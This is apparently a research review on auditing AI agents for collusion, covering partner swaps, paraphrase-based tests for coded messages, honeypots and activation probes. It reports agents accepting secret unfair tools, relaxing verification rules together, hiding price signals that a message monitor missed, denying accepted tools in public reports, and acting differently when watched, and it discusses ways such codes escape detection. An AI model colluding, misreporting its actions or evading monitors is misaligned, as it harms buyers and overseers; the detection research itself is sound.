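All four pairs should have the same costs, demand, public information, instructions, number of rounds and starting prices. A grim-trigger seller whose record begins with a low price from its rival will price low forever and look competitive with any partner. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) paired trained pricing agents with a scripted grim-trigger player and avoided this problem by starting both at the high price.

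An agent's memory is harder to hold fixed. If A keeps its notes about B, it may treat C as if C were B. If the tester erases the notes, prices may fall because A lost them rather than because its partner changed. An extra run in which A meets B again without the notes would separate the two effects.

Agents may also adapt to the newcomer during the test. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two-seller example, against 240 well-known strategies. When an opponent switched strategy mid-game, the models responded within a few rounds. The first rounds after a swap are therefore the best evidence of what an agent brought with it, because later rounds increasingly reflect what the new pair has learned.

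Swapping in a scripted partner has the advantage that the partner cannot learn. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used 13 fixed strategies, including the grim trigger, so that every model faced the same opponents. An opponent's rule stays fixed, but its moves can vary, since a strategy that copies the other player's last move will act differently against different models.

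Shared model weights, the numbers a network learns in training, can hide coordination. If C is a fresh copy of B's model, it has any convention stored in the weights, so A can coordinate with it as easily as with B and the estimate shrinks. A newcomer from another developer lacks the convention but probably has a different pricing style, which is why D is included.

### Pricing algorithms that trained apart

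Separately trained pricing algorithms provide the most direct evidence about tacit collusion, because they exchange no messages. In 2020, Calvano and his team swapped partners among their Q-learning agents and let them keep learning. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the agents' profit gain over competition fell from 85 per cent of the maximum to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered. The recovery took roughly 40,000 rounds, or about 14 months for a seller that changes its price every 15 minutes.

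In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum and Zahn found that collusion consistently broke down when trained algorithms moved to a test environment, and that prices tended to return to the competitive level. The algorithms colluded again once they were allowed to update, but only in the environment where they had updated. The breakdown matters to companies that train their pricing agents in a simulator.

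In a related experiment described by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, collusion survived the change of partner when each agent could see only its own last price. The researchers attribute this to the agents having too little information to tailor their strategies as closely to one opponent. Such agents also cannot respond to a rival's price cut, so the threat of punishment cannot explain the high prices.

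Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the swap on a larger scale. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents for two million rounds each, then switched learning off and randomly matched agents from different pairs 2,000 times. Their collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, fell from 0.669 to 0.134. This means that the average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53. The competitive price was 1.47, and in 7.4 per cent of the matches the average price was below it.

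Agents from pairs that had settled on the same price did no better together, with an index of 0.138, so having learned to collude at different prices does not seem to explain the strangers' results.

These figures can also be used in the four-cell estimate. If A and B trained together and C and D come from two other runs, the expected result is 0.669 − 0.134 − 0.134 + 0.134 = 0.535. If C and D come from the same run, they collude with each other, so the last term becomes 0.669 and the estimate doubles to 1.07. C and D must therefore have been trained separately from each other as well as from A and B.

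The agents seem to have learned a habit that works with one partner. As training continued and experimentation faded, each pair tried fewer and fewer combinations of prices. The agents had little or no experience with the other combinations, and they soon encounter those with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that no punishment mechanism sustains the high prices, partly because a forced price rise set off the same drop in prices as a forced cut.

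The swap alone does not show this. Two agents with genuine but different threats might also fail to collude, because each could mistake the other's punishment for a new price cut. The scripted grim-trigger player is a better test, since an agent could keep earning a high profit just by leaving its price unchanged. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the agents had undercut it, starting a permanent price war. These results come from Q-learning agents with small price tables in one simulated market, and other kinds of agent may learn strategies that work better with new partners.

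Collusion can return much faster than it did in the 2020 experiment. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) trained 1,000 pricing policies, then matched them with policies they had not trained against. The policies could adapt during games of 10,000 rounds, equivalent to about three months of repricing every 15 minutes. The researchers looked for combinations of starting policy and learning speed that neither company would gain by switching from. In one such combination, both companies started with policies that had colluded in training, and both used fast learning during the game. Their profits rose about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When one company had lower costs, it had more to gain from undercutting, and collusion did not last.

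Luo and colleagues also paired policies that had trained together, and random policies with identical starting values. These pairs could exceed 80 per cent with little or no adaptation. The paper suggests this might help auditors spot prior coordination. Prices that are high from the first round would point to shared training, while prices that climb over weeks would point to learning in the market. Shared training doesn't prove that the companies had an agreement, though, because both may have bought the same ready-trained product.

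### Changing only the description

In an identity swap, the tester can tell A that it faces a copy of itself, a different model or a person, without changing the actual counterpart. A belief about identity could support high prices without any threat. In the two-seller game, suppose A believes a copy of itself would make the same choice as A with probability p. If A treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, it expects a payoff of 10p + 2(1 − p) from pricing high and 5p + 15(1 − p) from pricing low. Pricing high has the higher expected payoff if p is above 13/18, or about 0.72. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but a language model could follow it even if it isn't.

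Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested the effect of such beliefs on four language models. The models played a public goods game, so the evidence concerns ordinary cooperation, with no buyer or other outsider to lose by it. In each of 20 rounds, each of two players receives 10 points and can put some of them into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6 and the players share it equally, so a player that contributes C out of a total of T earns

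(10 − C) + 0.8T.

Each point a player contributes lowers that player's payoff by 0.2 and raises the other player's by 0.8. Each player earns 16 per round if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes.

Long and Teplica told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing itself. In the first two of their three studies, the claim that a model was playing itself was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. They instructed some models to favour the common good and some to favour their own score, and gave others only the rules. Each combination ran for 100 games.

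Telling a model that it was playing itself raised or lowered its contributions by up to about 4 points. When both players had instructions to favour the common good, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if told it was playing itself. When both had selfish instructions, it contributed 3.0 points more. Qwen3 contributed 2.8 points less and 2.6 points more in the same two cases.

The effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. In the second study, Long and Teplica rephrased the instructions, stopped asking for reasons and no longer repeated the opponent's name every round. When both players had selfish instructions, GPT-4o's difference shrank from 3.0 points to 0.1, and Qwen3 went from contributing 2.6 points more to contributing 0.6 points less. The third study put four real copies of a model in the same game. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to favour the common good, contributed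 up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing itself, although it had contributed slightly less in the first study. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons in the third study were statistically significant.

Part of the effect may come from the repeated reminders of the opponent's name rather than from the opponent's identity. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on these reminders, and in a few games it treated them as messages from a human who wanted it to reconsider. A control that named a different model would show whether Claude Sonnet 4 reacts to its own name or to any name.

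Feedback between the players also complicates the results. Both models in a game received the new description, so from the second round on each was also reacting to the other's changed behaviour. In the first study, every model except Llama 4 already differed by 2 to 3 points in the first round, before any feedback. A tester could avoid the feedback by having A play against a script and changing only what A is told about the script.

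In a pricing test, if an identity swap lowered A's price, that would show that A's belief about its rival helps keep the price up. If the price stayed the same, the threat of retaliation could still be supporting it. The size and direction of the effect in the public goods game are a poor guide to what a current model would do in a market, because the four models are more than a year old and changing the prompt reversed the result.

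### Comparing a partner with an outsider

When agents exchange messages, the tester can swap the listener and edit the message at the same time, as Denamganaï's test for covert collusion does. If a message is coded, its intended partner should react to the exact wording, while an outsider who replaces that partner should react only to the meaning.

The idea builds on research into agents that learn to communicate, including two papers from 2019. Lowe and colleagues distinguished positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from positive listening, where a message changes another agent's behaviour. They found that correlations can miss positive listening, so they changed the message and observed the effect. Jaques and colleagues compared a listener's behaviour after the actual message with its average behaviour over all the messages the speaker might have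 sent. Averaged over messages, this difference equals the mutual information between message and action.

None of these measures distinguishes a code from plain speech, because replacing a whole message changes both its wording and its meaning. They also cover only the speaker's own partner. Denamganaï replaces the message with a paraphrase and also includes the outsider.

The test runs on logs after the market has closed. For each sampled round, the tester resends partner B's prompt to the same model in two versions, one with A's original message and one with the paraphrase. The outsider is a fresh copy of B's model given the same prompt without B's private instructions, memory or notes. The tester collects five replies to each version and sorts them into four actions: lower the asking price, hold it, raise it or withdraw it.

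The total variation distance measures how much the replies changed:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|.

Here p(a) and q(a) are the shares of replies with action a under the two versions of the message. Suppose B holds its price in four of five replies to the original and lowers it in one. After the paraphrase, it holds in one and lowers in four. The distance is then ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6.

Some of this distance is due to chance. With five replies to each version, a seller that ignored all messages and chose between holding and lowering by coin toss would show an average distance of about 0.25. The tester therefore collects five more replies to the original message and subtracts the distance between the two sets of replies to that message, which Denamganaï calls the noise floor. If B's noise floor is 0.2, its corrected score is 0.4. If the outsider's uncorrected score and noise floor are both 0.2,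 its corrected score is zero, and the gap between partner and outsider is 0.4.

Denamganaï tried the test in a simulated double auction with three sellers and three buyers, all built on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each seller could send the other sellers one message per hour for ten hours. In the markets with a code, a message from seller A meant that seller B should hold its asking price if it began with S and lower it if it began with L. A's messages came from a script with an S version and an L version of each remark, so the first letter was unrelated to what the remark said. Each of the five conditions had ten markets. Denamganaï replayed 40 rounds from each condition, except the one in which A's words sometimes contradicted the code, which was split into halves with 40 rounds replayed from each.

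The last column shows how many markets a separate monitor flagged after reading every seller's messages:

| Condition | Partner–outsider gap (95 per cent interval) | Markets flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, A states its intention openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
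| Joint reward and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code plus open statement: rounds where they agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
| Code plus open statement: rounds where they conflict | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | Same ten markets |

The gap was large wherever there was a code and close to zero elsewhere. It came from the partner, since in the first run of the markets with only a code, B's corrected score was 0.615 and the outsider's was 0.000. As the test required, the paraphrases changed the first letter in 236 of 240 cases and kept the meaning in 231, according to a language model that checked them. The same model had written the paraphrases, and it had barely passed its own accuracy test.

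A zero gap would be uninformative if the outsider ignored messages, so Denamganaï also measured how much the outsider's actions depended on what A said. When A stated its intention openly, the score was 0.052, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.104, so the outsider responded, but only slightly. In the markets without collusion, the interval included zero because the scripted remarks contained nothing a seller could act on. The low gap in those markets is therefore only weak evidence of how the test would behave in an honest market with many useful messages.

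The message monitor was Claude Haiku 5.5, which judged each market five times and went with the majority. It flagged fewer markets with the code alone than markets with no collusion, and it never named A and B as the suspicious pair. Denamganaï attributes the alarms to the unscripted sellers, who talked openly about price floors although they had no instructions to collude. A competition authority might well object to such talk between rivals, so some of the nine alarms could be correct. The monitor's false-positive rate therefore depends on whether this talk counts as collusion.

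The monitor gave a verdict on each market, while the partner–outsider test pooled rounds from ten markets into one average per condition. Denamganaï reports no false-positive rate or power for single markets. An auditor with one ten-hour market would have at most nine rounds to replay, because A's first message reaches B only in the second hour.

The experiment covers the easiest case for detection, because Denamganaï told the agents to use the code, wrote the speaker's messages and chose a signal that a paraphrase would destroy. Agents that hide a signal in their choice of topic would escape detection, because a good paraphrase keeps the topic. Agents that expect the test and authenticate their messages would also escape. If a convention is in the weights, the outsider shares it and the gap shrinks. Denamganaï suggests repeating the test with an outsider from another provider, because a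 larger gap would then suggest that the convention is in the weights.

### When there is no message to edit

The test found nothing in the markets where only a joint reward linked A and B. Tacitly colluding sellers pose the same problem, because each responds to prices that everyone can see.

A tester could edit a price in B's prompt instead of a message. Changing a rival's price from 9.97 to 9.96 makes little commercial difference, so a strong reaction from B but not from the outsider would suggest a code in the last digit, which would again be covert collusion. Changing the price from high to low gives both listeners an ordinary reason to respond. If B's plan to punish price cuts exists only in its private notes, the outsider lacks the plan and a gap between their reactions may appear. If the model would form the same plan from the public prices, both listeners retaliate and the gap is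 close to zero.

A full partner swap needs no messages, but the results for Q-learning agents may not apply to language models. Luo and colleagues gave language-model agents a history of earlier games before matching them with new opponents. Agents whose earlier games had been more collusive tended to sustain or rebuild collusion, even after an opponent had exploited them. If agents carry collusion over to new partners in this way, newcomers with a similar history will collude with A as readily as B did, and the four-cell estimate will be small.

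A small estimate can therefore mean either that no agents are coordinating or that they can coordinate with almost any partner. Price levels help to distinguish these cases. There is little sign of collusion if all four pairs price near the competitive benchmark. If they all price well above it, the agents may have a strategy that works with any similar partner, or the tester may have set the benchmark too low.

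## Honeypots: planted opportunities to collude

A honeypot is a planted opportunity to collude. It can test an agent before the agent enters a market, whereas a partner swap needs a pair of agents that may already be coordinating. Most published honeypots provide a message channel or an explicit offer, so they give evidence about open or covert collusion. Few test tacit collusion, which needs neither.

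### The parts of a honeypot

In the two-seller game, a tester might tell A and B the payoffs, give them a private chat and let them play for 50 rounds. The competitive benchmark is the low price, and a pair that agrees to price high doubles its profit. The chat lets the sellers make such an agreement, and the tester can check whether they did by reading a log of every price, message and line of reasoning. The tester also runs the game with the same payoffs and instructions but no chat. If sellers price high in 60 per cent of rounds with the chat and 20 per cent without it, the chat raises the rate of high pricing by 40 percentage points.

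A honeypot test also requires agents that compete when nothing tempts them to collude. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tried a repeated pricing game and an auction before settling on a different task. Neither market gave a usable test because fresh agents had no competitive default to return to, so Cahyono couldn't distinguish persistent collusion from inertia.

A honeypot doesn't help distinguish agents if all of them take the bait or none do. *GroupGuard* (2026) describes a way to choose better honeypots for agents already suspected of attacking a system together. Its honeypots are multiple-choice questions whose options have weights that rise from benign to malicious. The tester first tries each question in a simulation where the malicious agents are known. The question's score is the average weight of the options the malicious agents choose minus the average for the benign agents.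 A question that scores well may still fail in practice, because real colluders may answer differently from simulated attackers.

Honeypots differ in how much help they give the agent:

| Honeypot | What the tester plants | What taking the bait shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | An explicit offer of a way to collude | Willingness to accept that offer |
| Decoy partner | An agent that proposes or practises collusion | Willingness to go along with a colluding partner |
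| Unprompted opportunity | A situation where collusion pays, with no suggestion to collude | A tendency to start colluding unaided |

Only an unprompted opportunity comes close to testing tacit collusion, and even then the agents must have no way to exchange messages.

### Invitations that name the unfairness

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, openly offered secret tools to 12 language models in two four-player games. One was a bluffing card game, and the other involved harvesting apples and cleaning a shared river. The tool, described in the offer as unfair to the other players, was either a secret message channel or secret strategic hints. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also accepted.

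Ten models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused them at first. Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same tools neutrally, as private and exclusive but not as unfair. With this wording, Qwen accepted the channel in 58 per cent of trials and the hints in 90 per cent, while Claude accepted the channel in 100 per cent and the hints in 49 per cent. The responses of more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also depended on the wording.

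When the control offers were for fair tools open to every player, Qwen always accepted and Claude always refused. Claude's refusal of the unfair tools is therefore weak evidence that it objected to the unfairness. Under the neutral wording, both models accepted harmless tools much less often than secret ones, so they were not simply agreeing to everything.

Accepting an offer to collude is also different from colluding. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time but nearly always chose Claude as its partner, and since Claude refused, only 3 per cent of the offers led to an active alliance. In the card game, Zeng and Rudzicz let four small models use the tools. With the secret channel, colluders challenged other players' claims in 31 per cent of cases, down from 98 per cent, and their average score per game rose from 10 to 32. About three-quarters of the secret messages contained a pact not to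 challenge each other. The hints included an instruction to spare partners, so models that colluded under them were following instructions.

The agents could accept or refuse the offer, but they had no option to report it. Refusing keeps an agent out of a cartel but does not warn anyone about it, so a tester who wants to study reporting has to give agents a way to do it. Zeng and Rudzicz also found that some recent models denied having accepted a tool when only their public report was visible, so an agent's own account is a poor substitute for the log.

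Open invitations can also provide a control group for activation probes. Agents that read the same instruction to collude can choose differently, and *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) uses those that refused as controls.

### A rule that agents cannot follow

Cahyono tested collusion with a task in which two agents check each other's work. Each inspects a program for bugs, then accepts or rejects the other's result. The rule permits acceptance only if the agent has seen the other's complete log. Logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each message can hold only 200, so agents can follow the rule only by rejecting. They earn rewards for correctly judging whether the other's work was right, which usually favours acceptance. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted without seeing the complete logs.

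Shi and colleagues introduced the task earlier in 2026. *PROVE* (2026) reports that agents in that study came to accept each other's unverified work in 93.6 per cent of runs across ten models. Much of this began without any agreement. Of 100 agents built on Qwen3.6, 98 relaxed the rule in their private notes before they first accepted work without evidence. This resembles tacit collusion more closely than accepting a secret tool, because the agents learn from the reward rather than from an offer.

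One of Cahyono's experiments works like a decoy-partner test. After a pair had begun to collude, Cahyono erased one agent's memory, which left a newcomer facing an experienced colluder. When the reward had stopped, the colluder still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model, but the newcomer never did. When the reward continued, the results were:

| Model | Collusion returned: newcomer with colluder | Collusion began: two newcomers |
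|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

A colluding partner therefore sped up collusion in two of the three models, but only while collusion paid.

It is debatable whether this behaviour counts as collusion. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. They had stopped following a rule that nobody could satisfy, but they still rejected bad work once they could read the logs. An overseer has reason to worry about agents that waive a rule together, but the experiment provides no evidence that they would also conspire to approve work they knew was faulty.

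### Sellers with a message channel

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) gave agents in a market an opportunity to collude without prompting them to take it. Five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded a metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In every round, buyers submitted bids, sellers submitted asking prices, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. Each trade was priced midway between the bid and the ask.

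The sellers could send one another a message each round. The instructions did not suggest colluding, although Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take the channel as an "implicit nudge". They ran ten sessions with the channel and ten without, all using GPT-4.1. In further sessions with the channel, they warned sellers about an overseer, added a message from the chief executive demanding high margins, or did both. Denamganaï later ran the partner–outsider test in the same auction.

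| Condition | Average trade price (95 per cent interval) | Total seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | 451 |
| Messages and overseer | 86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) | 365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | 96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | 378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | 96.16 (95.65 to 96.55) | 450 |

Sellers with the channel set higher asking prices, which grew more alike over time. Another language model read the sellers' private reasoning and found more signs of coordination. But the average trade price was barely above the competitive benchmark of 90, and the sellers earned less in total. Dividing profit by the margin per trade suggests roughly 43 trades per session with the channel and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers seem to have held out for high prices and lost sales. Buyers were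 worse off, but the attempt does not meet the definition of collusion, which requires that the sellers benefit.

The benchmark is also imprecise. With five sellers, five buyers and one lot each per round, any price between 80 and 100 balances supply and demand, and 90 is the price that splits the gains evenly. A price of 96 could mean that the sellers colluded or that they bargained harder. Adding a sixth seller would make the benchmark much more precise, because competition to avoid being left without a buyer should push the price down towards 80.

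The pressure condition has a similar problem. The chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that did not maintain healthy margins and said management was scoring their average trade price. These messages gave each seller its own reason to hold out for a high price, whatever the others did.

Only the sessions without messages tested tacit collusion. In those sessions, the sellers' reasoning contained some signs of coordination, but they did not charge supracompetitive prices after the first ten rounds. By contrast, the pairs of pricing agents that Fish and her co-authors studied reached high prices without communicating. Coordinating is harder for five sellers facing buyers that bargain than for two sellers facing a fixed demand curve.

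Sellers in other auctions have colluded much more explicitly. In an informal experiment with three sellers and three buyers, models from several developers used an optional chat to propose minimum asking prices and take turns winning, although their instructions never mentioned coordination. When sellers could not message one another, some of them fixed prices with individual buyers instead. Testers who close one channel should therefore check the others.

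### A private channel inside a team

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) planted an opportunity to collude among agents that were supposed to cooperate. In one environment, agents divided up software tasks, and each agent's reward depended on its skills, the task's priority and whether another agent chose the same task. Two randomly chosen agents received a private channel, with no hint that they should use it to collude. In the matched control, the same agents worked on the same problem with only the public channel.

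To measure collusion in the agents' actions, Nakamura and colleagues first calculated each agent's regret, the extra reward it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. They then defined

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair.

Suppose the two agents with the private channel have regrets of 1 and 3, an average of 2, and the other four average 5. The coalition advantage is 5 − 2 = 3, so the pair ended up closer to its best available outcome than the others did. A language-model judge also rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

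Across 19 models, with ten problems each, the private channel raised the judge's score by 0.51 (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.71). It also raised coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so that increase could easily be due to chance. The private channel changed what agents wrote, but there was no reliable sign that the pair gained from it.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that most models showed a propensity to collude. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but it would rise in at least 11 about a third of the time if the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall. When Nakamura and colleagues instructed the pair to maximise its joint reward, advantage rose in 15 models. This is a positive control, since it shows that the measure can respond when agents are colluding.

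In a follow-up over 50 problems, the channel did raise GPT-4.1-mini's coalition advantage, by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues picked this model because it had shown a large effect in the first ten problems, and they call the result exploratory. The 50 problems appear to include those ten, so 50 new ones would have been a stronger test.

The messages can be hard to tell from ordinary teamwork. In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, one agent claims a task that suits it, suggests that its partner take another and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. The private channel also gives the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of that extra room from the effect of secrecy. A tester could separate the two by giving the control pair an extra channel of the same size that everyone can read.

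### When no agent takes the bait

Suppose an agent refuses to collude in all 100 independent trials of a honeypot. If its true rate of collusion were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.0295, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3 per cent. Ten trials without collusion give an upper bound of about 26 per cent, and 1,000 give 0.3 per cent.

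Repeating one prompt does not show how a model would behave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the secret channel in all 100 trials when the offer called it unfair, which puts the upper bound on its acceptance rate for that offer at 3 per cent. It accepted every time when the offer described the channel neutrally. A tester therefore needs many different scenarios, and should calculate the error from the variation between scenarios rather than the number of runs.

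The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. Let c be its rate of collusion when it does not recognise the test and r the share of tests it recognises. If it never colludes in a test it recognises, the observed rate is

(1 − r) × c.

An agent that would collude 10 per cent of the time but recognises 80 per cent of tests has an observed collusion rate of 2 per cent (0.2 × 10 per cent). It would get through 100 trials without colluding about 13 per cent of the time. If a tester knew that the agent had failed to recognise only 20 of those trials, the upper bound would be about 14 per cent instead of 3 per cent. In practice the recognition rate, r, is unknown, because an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

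### Evidence that agents notice tests

None of these experiments measures how often agents recognise a honeypot. Nakamura and colleagues say so, though they used realistic tasks and varied the simulations from run to run, which earlier research links to lower awareness of being tested. Zeng and Rudzicz leave for later work the question of how agents act when they believe they are being observed. An offer described as secret and unfair may well look like a test, which is another possible reason why some models refused it and accepted the neutral version.

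The auction gives some evidence that agents respond to being watched. With an overseer, the average trade price fell from 90.52 to 86.24, and one seller planned a message that would invite others to share information without signalling collusion. The warning may not explain the whole price drop, because sellers were also limited to five characters per message once the overseer detected strong collusion, which makes coordination harder. When the chief executive applied pressure, the overseer made almost no difference to prices.

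Agents sometimes try to collude even when they know about an overseer. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate after their messages were limited, using signals as short as a single downward arrow. An agent that recognises a test might likewise collude anyway, which would make the observed rate higher than the formula above implies.

A tester can run the same honeypot with different descriptions to measure how much an agent's beliefs about the test affect its behaviour. One version might say that the market is a simulation, and another that real customers will pay the prices. A large difference in behaviour would mean that the honeypot's result depends on these beliefs. The tester could also compare agents that are warned that an activation probe is monitoring them with agents that are not.

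### The entrapment objection

Accepting a planted offer shows that an agent has a propensity to collude under the test conditions, but not that it colludes in deployment, where it may never receive such an offer. This objection is strongest when the tester supplies both the means to collude and the pressure to do so. GPT-4.1 accepted the secret hints every time when instructed to maximise survival and points, but only 14 per cent of the time without that instruction. In Cahyono's task, an agent that followed the rule usually gave up the reward.

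A matched control partly answers the objection, because it measures what the opportunity adds to the agent's ordinary behaviour. To estimate the effect in deployment, the tester also needs to know how often such opportunities arise. If a private channel raises the share of markets with collusion by 20 percentage points and 5 per cent of real markets have such a channel, these channels add collusion in about 1 per cent of all markets. The estimate could be too low if it counts only channels between sellers, because some sellers in the informal auction experiment fixed prices with buyers when they could not message other sellers.

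Entrapment is less of a concern in tests of tacit collusion, because sellers in an ordinary market already have the opportunity to collude if they meet repeatedly and see one another's prices. It is harder to build a control without that opportunity. In the two-seller game, a tester could do this by changing how long the sellers expect to face each other. The game could continue after each round with probability 0.9 in the test and 0.3 in the control. If the sellers care equally about profits in every round, these probabilities act as the discount factor. A grim trigger can sustain the high price only when the discount factor is above 0.5, so it works in the test but not in the control.

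The sellers would know these probabilities, start each game with an empty memory and have no way to send messages. Their opening prices are the fairest comparison, because games average ten rounds in one version and about 1.4 in the other. Sellers that open high only in the longer version are responding to the prospect of future rounds, which is what tacit collusion requires. High opening prices in both versions would need another explanation, such as a misunderstanding of the payoffs or a habit of cooperating whatever the consequences.

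## Reading model activations for signs of coordination

A honeypot shows only what agents do, whereas an activation probe is meant to detect collusion from a model's internal activations, even if the agents' messages look innocent. Most of the evidence concerns covert collusion, because researchers usually created the colluders by giving them secret instructions. A few experiments looked at uninstructed collusion, but their results were weak and none involved setting prices.

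### How a probe scores one agent

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for it, called activations. In Qwen3-32B, each list has 5,120 numbers. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations for the last token of an agent's public response, taken from layers near the middle of the model. By that token, the model has processed the agent's instructions, the conversation and the response.

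To train a probe, they label each list as coming from a colluder or an honest agent. They rescale every number to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the two groups. Scaled to a length of one, these weights form a direction d. An agent's score is how far its rescaled activations z extend in that direction:

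s = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Suppose each list had only two numbers and d were (0.8, 0.6). An agent with activations (3, 1) would score 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0. An agent with activations (0.4, −0.2) would score 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.2.

A probe can use any difference between the colluding and honest agents in its training data. If the colluders wrote longer messages, its score might partly measure message length. The meaning of a high score therefore depends on which agents were chosen for each group.

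### From several agents to one group score

Suppose four agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.2 and −0.2, and the auditor wants one number for the group. The auditor could take the highest score, 3.0, which Rose and colleagues call Peak Suspicion. Their Deception Split instead assumes exactly two of the four are colluding and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, giving 2.8.

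An auditor rarely knows how many agents are colluding. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman therefore use a scan statistic, a method that statisticians first developed to find unusual regions on a map. For every possible group of suspects C, it compares the average score inside the group with the average outside it:

S(C) = (average in C − average outside C) ÷ √(1/number in C + 1/number outside C).

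The group score is the largest value of S(C), and the agents in that C are the suspects. The divisor allows for the fact that averages of very few scores vary more by chance. For the four scores above, the calculation is:

| Suspects | Average inside | Average outside | Divisor | S(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scorer | 3.00 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.85 |
| Two highest | 2.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.80 |
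| Three highest | 1.93 | −0.20 | 1.15 | 1.85 |

The scan picks out the first two agents. For any number of suspects, the highest scorers give the largest value, so a group of eight agents requires seven comparisons instead of 254.

Mohsin and Rahman also try a version based on likelihoods. For each agent, it calculates the logarithm of how many times more probable the score would be for a colluder than for an honest agent, then adds up the positive results. If colluders' scores averaged 3, honest agents' scores averaged 0 and both had a standard deviation of 1, a score of s would give 3s − 4.5. The four agents would get 4.5, 3.3, −3.9 and −5.1, so the group score would be 7.8 and the first two would again be the suspects.

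### Why no statistic is best for every group

Rose and colleagues built HELIOS, a statistical framework that treats detecting collusion as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that no agents collude, and the alternative is that some unknown subgroup does. The researchers know of no test that is most powerful against every possible subgroup, and they think one is unlikely to exist.

Suppose honest scores are independent and normally distributed with a known average, and collusion raises each colluder's score by the same amount. If only agents A and B could be colluding, the most powerful test would use the sum of their scores. If only C and D could be colluding, it would use the sum of theirs, so no single test is most powerful in both cases.

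The number of colluders matters too. The table compares two statistics for eight agents whose honest scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with both tests set to a false-positive rate of 5 per cent:

| Effect of collusion | Power of the highest score | Power of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Raises one agent's score by 3 | 71 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Raises six agents' scores by 1 each | 35 per cent | 68 per cent |

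Another choice is whether to compare agents with one another or with a fixed standard. If the highest score in a group of four is compared with a fixed threshold, the false-positive rate rises from 5 to 37 per cent when a new task raises every honest agent's score by 1. Deception Split and the scan statistic compare agents with one another, so the increase cancels out. For the same reason, both are zero if all four agents collude and each scores 3.0, so they miss the collusion.

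Peak Suspicion and Deception Split each follow from a standard statistical test, provided the agents' scores are independent and normally distributed. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the scores will generally not be independent, as expected when agents read and answer the same messages.

### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues tested these ideas on NARCBench, a benchmark with three parts. In the first, Core, committees of four agents discuss 50 cases from 17 fields, then choose between two options. In the collusion runs, two agents receive a secret reason to push for the worse option and a private channel for planning. For example, two members of a hospital committee learn that the hospital's largest benefactor wants a particular patient to get a liver. The team trained on the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted for the assigned option and their messages showed coordination.

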